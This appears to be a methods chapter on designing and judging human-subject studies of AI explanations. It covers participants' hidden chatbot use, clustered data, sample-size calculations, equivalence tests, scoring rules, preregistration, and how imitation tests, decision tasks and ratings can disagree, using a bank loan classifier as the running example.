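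If a study finds that attributions don't help, participants may have misread them in a way that a few minutes of training would correct. Training should cover what the explanation leaves out as well as what it shows. But if the bank plans to send applicants a list of features with no instructions, the study's participants shouldn't get training either.

Researchers can add a few unanswerable questions of their own, preferably after the main task, since the questions may teach people how to read the explanation. Asking participants whether they understood is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of those who saw the least correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group scored close to chance. Written answers were more revealing, as 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlights and never mentioned the curve underneath.

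The timing of a screening test also matters, because screening people on the explanation itself after assigning them to groups can make a useless explanation look helpful. Suppose half of all participants are careful and correctly predict 80% of a classifier's outputs, while the other half are careless and predict 60%. If the explanation is useless, the groups with and without it both average 70%. But if the researchers quiz only the group with explanations and remove everyone who fails, and all the careless people fail, that group averages 80% and the explanation appears to add 10 points. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by turning away people who failed a comprehension check twice, before they assigned anyone to a group.

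### Participants who secretly use AI

A participant can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with records of the studies they had completed. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.00% of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of these users had used it for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

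The true rate could be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on AI more than the average worker does. Rates also vary between studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions at one laboratory.

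The share of participants suspected of using AI can differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. Based mainly on records of copying and pasting, they suspected that 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 MTurk participants had used AI.

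AI agents that complete a whole study with no human involvement seem to be rarer. Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, writes that the company compared ten platforms and found agents in at most about 1% of responses on every platform except MTurk. Prolific has an obvious interest in that result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports 16% for MTurk.

Even a little AI use by participants makes an effect harder to detect. If a chatbot that ignores the explanation supplies 10% of the answers in every group, a true effect of 4 points shrinks to 3.6, and the study needs nearly a quarter more participants. Unequal use across groups is worse because it biases the comparison. People who have to read long explanations may turn to a chatbot more often than people who see only "refuse, 0.91", and the difference between the groups will partly reflect the chatbot's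 skill.

No single precaution against participants using AI is enough. Prolific's own detector checks only free text, but participants in these tests mostly choose between fixed answers, and about half of the affected submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved fixed or exact answers. Removing people who finish quickly wouldn't help, because Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were no faster than the rest. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave one-word or irrelevant answers. On Prolific, they asked a group of 50 not to use AI and suspected nobody in it, but the difference between none and four suspected users could easily be due to chance.

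It makes sense to ask participants not to use AI, to record when they paste text or switch windows, and to ask at the end whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. For a small study with high stakes, researchers can test people in person, as Hase and Bansal did.

### Why 20 answers from one person are not 20 observations

Some loan officers are more accurate than others, so answers from the same officer tend to be related. Twenty answers from one officer therefore contain less information than one answer from each of 20 officers. Answers about the same file are also related, because an easy file is easy for nearly everyone. An analysis that treats every answer as independent will give confidence intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small.

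If the 712,930 submissions in the data on secret AI use were independent, the 95% interval around the 1.00% rate would run from about 0.98% to 1.02%. Sehgal and colleagues accounted for each worker having made many submissions, and their interval is much wider, from 0.72% to 1.32%. Because so few workers account for most of the AI use, the data estimate this rate only about as precisely as 4,200 independent submissions would.

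The simplest remedy is to give each person a single score, such as the share of files judged correctly, and compare the scores, as Baer and colleagues did. This accounts for differences between people but ignores differences between items.

A mixed model handles both. For a study with and without explanations, it could be:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × E + person + item

Here p is the probability of a right answer, E is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 if not, and b is the effect of the explanation. The person term is higher for more skilled people, and the item term is higher for easier items. The model estimates how much both terms vary and accounts for this in the uncertainty of b.

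Xuan and colleagues used a model with these two terms, in which the explanation has the same effect on every item, apart from chance. If explanations help with some files and mislead people on others, the model needs another term that lets b vary between items. Without it, the interval for b can still be too narrow.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For a study with 200 people, researchers draw 200 names at random, putting each name back before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. They draw the items in the same way and recalculate the effect. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Hase and Bansal resampled both people and items, but they had only about four people for each combination of data and explanation, and a bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with so few.

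### How many people a study needs

Suppose officers who see the classifier's output and confidence are right about 80% of files, and the bank would pay for explanations that raised this to 84%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, which they call 80% power, using a test at the 5% level. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

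n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,443

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of a single judgement in the two conditions, and 0.04 is the difference to detect.

If each officer judges m files, and the correlation between two judgements by the same officer is ρ, the number of judgements has to be multiplied by

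design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 files each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The study then needs about 4,185 judgements per condition, which means 210 officers. Giving each officer more files helps less and less:

| Files per officer | Design effect | Officers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 405 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 275 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 210 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 177 |
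| 100 | 10.9 | 158 |

Even with unlimited files per officer, the study would need about 145 officers per condition. The size of the effect matters much more than the number of files. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes only 29 officers per condition with 20 files each, which is why small studies can find only large effects. Researchers should plan for the smallest effect that would matter to the bank, provided it is below the ceiling calculated with Guo and colleagues' method.

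Variation between files further increases the number of officers needed. If both groups judge the same files, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but differences in how much the explanation helps do not. Suppose the explanation's effect varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 files, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 10 ÷ √20, or 2.2 points. Detecting a 4-point effect with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 4 ÷ 2.8, or 1.4 points, so 20 files would be too few to establish the effect for loan files in general, however many officers took part. With 98 files, this variation would account for half of the allowed variance, and the study would need about 420 officers per condition, each judging 20 of the files.

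The same problem affects debugging tests, where the items are whole models. If 200 inspectors all judge the same faulty classifier and the same sound one, the study can estimate precisely how people judge those two classifiers. But any wider claim rests on a sample of one faulty classifier and one sound one, however many inspectors the study recruits.

### When "no significant difference" is not evidence of no difference

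A study that is too small will often find no significant effect whether or not there is one. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They set a margin in advance, based on how large an effect would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version, which only has to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

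Baer and colleagues set their margin at 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. Three of their comparisons came out differently:

| Correctness of the highlights | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | A loss, possibly larger than the margin |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |

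The comparison of 85% with 100% is inconclusive. The interval includes zero but also extends past −0.10, so there may be no loss or one large enough to matter. This result therefore doesn't show that people tolerate explanations that are 85% correct. The estimated losses for the steps from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% are close, and their intervals overlap heavily, so the results also don't show that the second step matters more.

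The comparison was inconclusive partly because people varied more than expected. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 0.173 in each group, but it was 0.237 with fully correct highlights and 0.179 with highlights that were 85% correct. They would have needed about 74 people in each of these groups, instead of 51, to get the precision they had planned for. A pilot study can reveal such a problem early.

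Ruling out a small effect can take more people than detecting one. If officers are right 80% of the time with or without explanations, it takes about 250 officers per condition to show that accuracy differs by less than 4 percentage points between the two conditions. This again assumes 20 files per officer and a correlation of 0.1.

### Pay and scoring

People can aim for a good score only if they know how researchers will score them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) recommends telling participants the scoring rule and using the same rule to pay them and to analyse their decisions. The paper examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 clearly used the same rule for pay and analysis, and 14 paid everyone a flat rate.

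Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 point and a default costs it 5. To maximise profit, a loan officer should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%. An officer who is paid for each correct decision should instead lend whenever the chance is above 50%. If researchers pay for correct decisions but score the results by profit, they will count a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying as a mistake, even though it was the officer's best choice under the payment scheme.

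Participants also need enough information to work out the best decision, such as the share of applicants who repay. Hullman and colleagues judged that only 10 of the 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition. A common fault was to tell people how accurate the model had been on other data, then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. This mismatch can easily arise when researchers add extra mistakes to a joint-task test.

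A randomized study with an unclear scoring rule can still show that explanations changed people's accuracy, but not that people decided badly, because they may have been pursuing a different goal. Bonuses, like those Bansal and colleagues paid for high accuracy, make the goal clearer only if participants know how bonuses are earned and researchers analyse the results by the same rule.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

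Researchers can make almost any study produce a significant result if they choose the outcome, exclusions and comparisons after seeing the data. Preregistration, publishing a dated plan before collecting data, lets readers see such choices. For a test of explanations, the plan should name one main outcome and state the number of people and items, the exclusion rules, the statistical model and the largest effect that would count as negligible. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory.

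In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably. Exclusion rules will therefore miss some careless participants and may remove some honest ones. Researchers should apply the same rules to every group, and report the number excluded from each group and the result with everyone included.

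The researchers should also specify in the plan how they will correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The Šidák correction, which Xu and Malkin used, is slightly less strict. Tukey's method, which Xuan and colleagues used, suits comparisons between every pair of groups.

Baer and colleagues made five planned comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, arguing that each answered a separate question. A correction would not have changed their conclusions, because the three reductions they found had p-values of 0.006 or less, below the threshold of 0.01 given by dividing 0.05 by five.

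### A checklist for judging a published study

1. Do the participants resemble the people who will use the explanations, and does the task resemble what those people will do?
2. Did the control group see everything the other group saw except the explanation, including the model's output and confidence where the task allows?
3. Did the researchers assign people at random, and did they avoid screening only one group afterwards?
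4. Did participants know what the explanation could not tell them?
5. Could people score well without learning anything from the explanation, for example by following an accurate AI, guessing the true label or reading a leaked answer?
6. Does the paper report false alarms as well as detected faults, or accuracy when the AI is wrong as well as when it is right?
7. How many people, items and models did the study include, and does the analysis allow for the variation between them?
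8. If the result is "no effect", is the interval narrow enough to exclude an effect that would matter?
9. Did participants know the rule by which the researchers scored them?
10. Did the researchers choose the main outcome in advance, and how many other comparisons did they make?
11. How many people did they exclude from each group, and does the result hold with everyone included?
12. What did they do to discourage and detect secret use of AI?

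## When the same explanations take more than one test

A bank that wants explanations to improve its officers' decisions might run an imitation test instead of testing the decisions themselves, because an imitation test doesn't need records of who repaid. This makes sense only if explanations that help people predict the classifier also help them decide. A few studies have given people the same explanations and measured more than one outcome.

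### One pricing model, shown in four ways

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The participants had help from a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount to the price for each unit of a feature, such as $1,000 per square foot.

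In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed or hid the amount it added for each feature. The fifth group had no model. The visible amounts count as an explanation here. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment.

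After ten practice apartments, people with a model went through three steps for each of 12 new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers then calculated

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of it|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate|

A small simulation error is a good result on an imitation test. A small deviation is good when the model is accurate but bad when it makes a large mistake. The researchers gave the last two apartments more bathrooms than bedrooms so that the model would make large mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms alone raised the predicted price by $700,000.

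Seeing how the model worked helped people predict it when it was simple, and they predicted the visible two-feature model best by a wide margin. On ordinary apartments, they did not clearly follow that model more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature model, even though people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's. On the apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced, people who could see how it worked corrected the error less than people who couldn't, staying closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same three results.

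Showing people the model's workings didn't always help them predict its output either. In both experiments, people predicted the eight-feature model with visible workings less accurately than the other versions. The researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the data.

They suggest two reasons why people might miss a visible model's mistakes. The extra numbers may distract them from the odd layout. People may also have stayed close to their guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Those who understood the two-feature model had guessed that it would predict a high price. Those who saw a hidden model tended to guess too low, apparently because they wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout. That assumption may have helped them judge the apartment.

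In the third experiment, people priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model, and the visible models no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm returned, so people's own guesses can't fully explain the harm. Adding a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and removed most of the difference between visible and hidden models. For the more extreme of two apartments, the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.101, so some harm may have persisted. A bank would need a way to detect unusual applications before it could use such warnings.

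These experiments also show a risk of measuring several outcomes in one session, because guessing the model's output may change the decision that follows. In a pilot study, people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction, and those with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had probably learned the amounts from earlier apartments, so their first estimates weren't unaided. Giving each task to a separate group avoids both problems.

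The experiments had so many participants that the harm on the three-bathroom apartments is well established. But every large mistake came from the same flaw in how the model valued bathrooms, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about other kinds of mistakes.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used separate groups for the two tests in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 correctly. It explained half of its answers with four similar plates and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answers and explanations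 and made their own decisions.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who preferred it after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it after deciding | 37% | 63% |

People predicted the AI equally well with either explanation, but people making decisions caught significantly more of its mistakes when the explanation showed similar plates. They still preferred the other explanation, while people predicting the AI preferred the one with similar plates.

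The tests disagree less than this suggests. The figures in the table imply that people made about 74% of decisions correctly with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists, so comparing only overall accuracy would have shown no difference in either test. Each person also saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

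The imitation test was also weak. Participants saw how much fat each plate really contained, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI 75% of the time, well above the 64% that people averaged. No group predicted without explanations, so the test couldn't show whether either kind helped. A test in which the AI was right and wrong equally often might have shown a difference between the two kinds.

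The researchers think the results differ because the tasks demand different amounts of effort. People who have to predict the AI must study the explanation, while people making a decision can glance at the AI's answer and move on. In a small follow-up, 11 people thought aloud as they made the same decisions, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the imitation test had. Thinking aloud may have made them read the explanations more carefully. Eleven people are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a reason to collect think-aloud comments from a separate group.

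### Beating a model without understanding it well

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study that measured task performance, understanding of the model and knowledge of its faults in the same 42 people. Participants predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it had visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Half could question a chatbot about the plots, and the other half could read a fixed set of questions and answers.

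After 16 practice cases with feedback, people's predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model worked, where guessing would give 20%, and 33% of the questions about where it went wrong, where guessing would give 17%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to only about 35% of the questions about how it worked and 20% of the questions about where it went wrong.

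People can therefore improve on a model that they only partly understand. The participants may have known that fewer people cycle in strong wind, or learned from the feedback how far to adjust the predictions. The study can't show whether the improvement came from this knowledge, the feedback or the plots, because every participant saw the plots and nobody worked without the model.

The chatbot made no significant difference to any of the three measures. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change that result much, but a sample of 42 people is too small to support that prediction. Their results for understanding are compatible with an advantage of 10 points or more for the chatbot.

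### Choosing between two models and predicting one

A developer may use the same heatmaps to choose a model and to predict its behaviour. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested both uses on people with some experience of machine learning. In the first task, a kind of debugging test, participants judged which of two models was more likely to be right about each image. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on wrong labels, so it detected cars, vans and lorries instead. In the second task, a counterfactual simulation, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a sound model's output.

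Some people saw heatmaps only during practice, and others saw them throughout. The researchers used SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an artificial "oracle" heatmap, drawn by rules that made it point to the right answer. In the first task, for example, the oracle heatmap highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train, and another object if it hadn't.

| Heatmap | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
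|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No heatmap made a significant difference to either task after a correction for multiple comparisons. Across the six groups with heatmaps, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.12. This is weak evidence about whether the tests agree, because *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* had 43 participants in seven groups, and most of the averages have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

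The participants' written descriptions were a third measure. Going by the published percentages, 5 of the 12 people with oracle heatmaps mentioned the faulty model's behaviour on cars, compared with 1 of the 6 without heatmaps, but the oracle group didn't choose significantly better. In the blurring task, 5 of the 6 people without heatmaps noticed that blurring never changed the output when the model had found no bus or train. Only 3 of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM mentioned this.

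Half of the blurring questions used images with no bus or train. If the model was right about those images, someone who applied the pattern to them and guessed on the rest would have scored about 75%. The people without heatmaps averaged 57%, so most of them apparently described the pattern without using it consistently.

### Ratings of explanations

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people to rate it. Ratings would be useful if people who rated an explanation highly had learned more from it, or if better explanations got higher ratings.

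Evidence is mixed on whether people who give high ratings perform better. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the classifier gave its output. They estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct counterfactual prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Both intervals include zero, but they don't establish that ratings are useless, because they also include an effect of 5 points per step, which would make a difference of 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings.

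In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. In that group, the correlations for the five ratings ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. With less correct highlights, most were close to zero. Even with fully correct highlights, the correlations ranged only from −0.15 to 0.10 among people who got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right.

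This may mean that people can't judge what they have learned from a misleading explanation. But each group had only about 50 people, so the difference between correlations of 0.35 and 0.05 could be due to chance. The comparison was also exploratory.

*Beyond Satisfaction* examined both possible uses of ratings. Its 189 participants learned to choose the age at which people should claim a US state pension to receive the most money over their lives. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age according to a calculator. One group saw only that age. A second group also saw a placebo explanation, such as a statement that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third group also saw a reason they could apply to other cases, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then answered ten new cases without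 explanations.

| | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanation | 3.05 |
| Reusable reason | 2.52 |

People given reusable reasons made significantly smaller errors than people given placebo explanations. There was weaker evidence that they made smaller errors than people given no explanation (p = 0.073), but they did earn significantly larger accuracy bonuses than that group. People given reusable reasons and people given placebos were about equally satisfied with the AI. An equivalence test narrowly ruled out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

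People who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was −0.32), but the ratings for reusable reasons and placebos did not differ by a statistically significant amount. People who do well may credit the explanation, whatever it contained. A correlation between ratings and performance is therefore not enough to justify choosing the explanation with the higher rating.

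In a larger study with similar results, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer questions with an AI's suggestions and one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. Ratings differed significantly between the kinds of explanation but accuracy didn't, and the correlation between an individual's rating and accuracy was only 0.15. Ratings correlated more strongly with trust (0.56), but they showed no link to how often people accepted the AI's advice, so trust may not predict what people do either.

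Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found a gap between opinion and behaviour. In their first experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but followed both models' predictions equally closely. The difference in confidence was small and not significant in the second experiment.

### How the tests come apart

An explanation that makes a mistaken refusal look natural can help an applicant predict it and discourage a loan officer from overturning it.

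Suppose the loan classifier is right about 80 of 100 applications. One participant has learned its rules well enough to predict 95 of its outputs, but sees nothing wrong with the rules and accepts every output, and so makes 80 right decisions. Another ignores the classifier and judges 85 applications correctly. If this person's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, their decisions will match its outputs on only about 71 applications. The first participant does far better on an imitation test, even though the second makes better decisions.

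Even when people can predict an output, they need some idea of what it should be to recognise it as a mistake. The apartment model's workings were fully visible, so anyone could calculate what it would add for three bathrooms. But to realise that the price was absurd, people had to notice that the apartment had only one bedroom. Similarly, an inspector could learn that a classifier rejects everyone from one district, predict every rejection there, and still approve the classifier because the district has a bad reputation.

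### When a cheaper test can stand in for a costlier one

Sometimes an imitation test directly measures the outcome that matters, as when applicants want to know what the bank will decide. Predicting the model's answer is also the same as finding the best decision when the model is always right, as the pension calculator is. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the two differ only on its mistakes, but the bank may employ officers to catch those mistakes.

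Baer and colleagues suggest using prediction as a minimum requirement. If people can't predict an AI from its explanations in a simple, controlled task, those explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. The requirement is reasonable when the benefit depends on understanding the model, as it does for an officer who has to learn when the classifier fails. But it would wrongly reject explanations that help in other ways. A highlighted path through a maze lets people check the AI's answer without helping them predict its answer for the next maze. The word lists in the study by Arora and colleagues helped people change a classifier's output but not predict it.

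Choosing the best of several explanations requires stronger evidence. As with a simulator, the test that is easier to run has to rank them in the same order as the harder one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a test that is even easier to run, approximating each explanation's usefulness to people with a trained simulator's score. It cites earlier work that found a positive correlation between the two, but that correlation may not hold for a different task or kind of explanation.

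A bank with 20 candidate explanations could check whether the two tests rank explanations similarly by running both on five of them, including a placebo and at least one explanation it expects to be good. Two unrelated tests would put three explanations in the same order one time in 6, but five only one time in 120. Adding participants makes each ranking more reliable, but it can't make up for comparing too few explanations. The joint-task ranking should include accuracy on the classifier's mistakes, because the two kinds of explanation in the food study differed only on those.

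If the rankings agree, the bank can use the imitation test to narrow down the other 15 and run a joint-task test on the best few. If they disagree, it could save money by simplifying the decision task instead, for example by using shorter files and fewer officers in a first round. Participants would still judge whether an applicant will repay.
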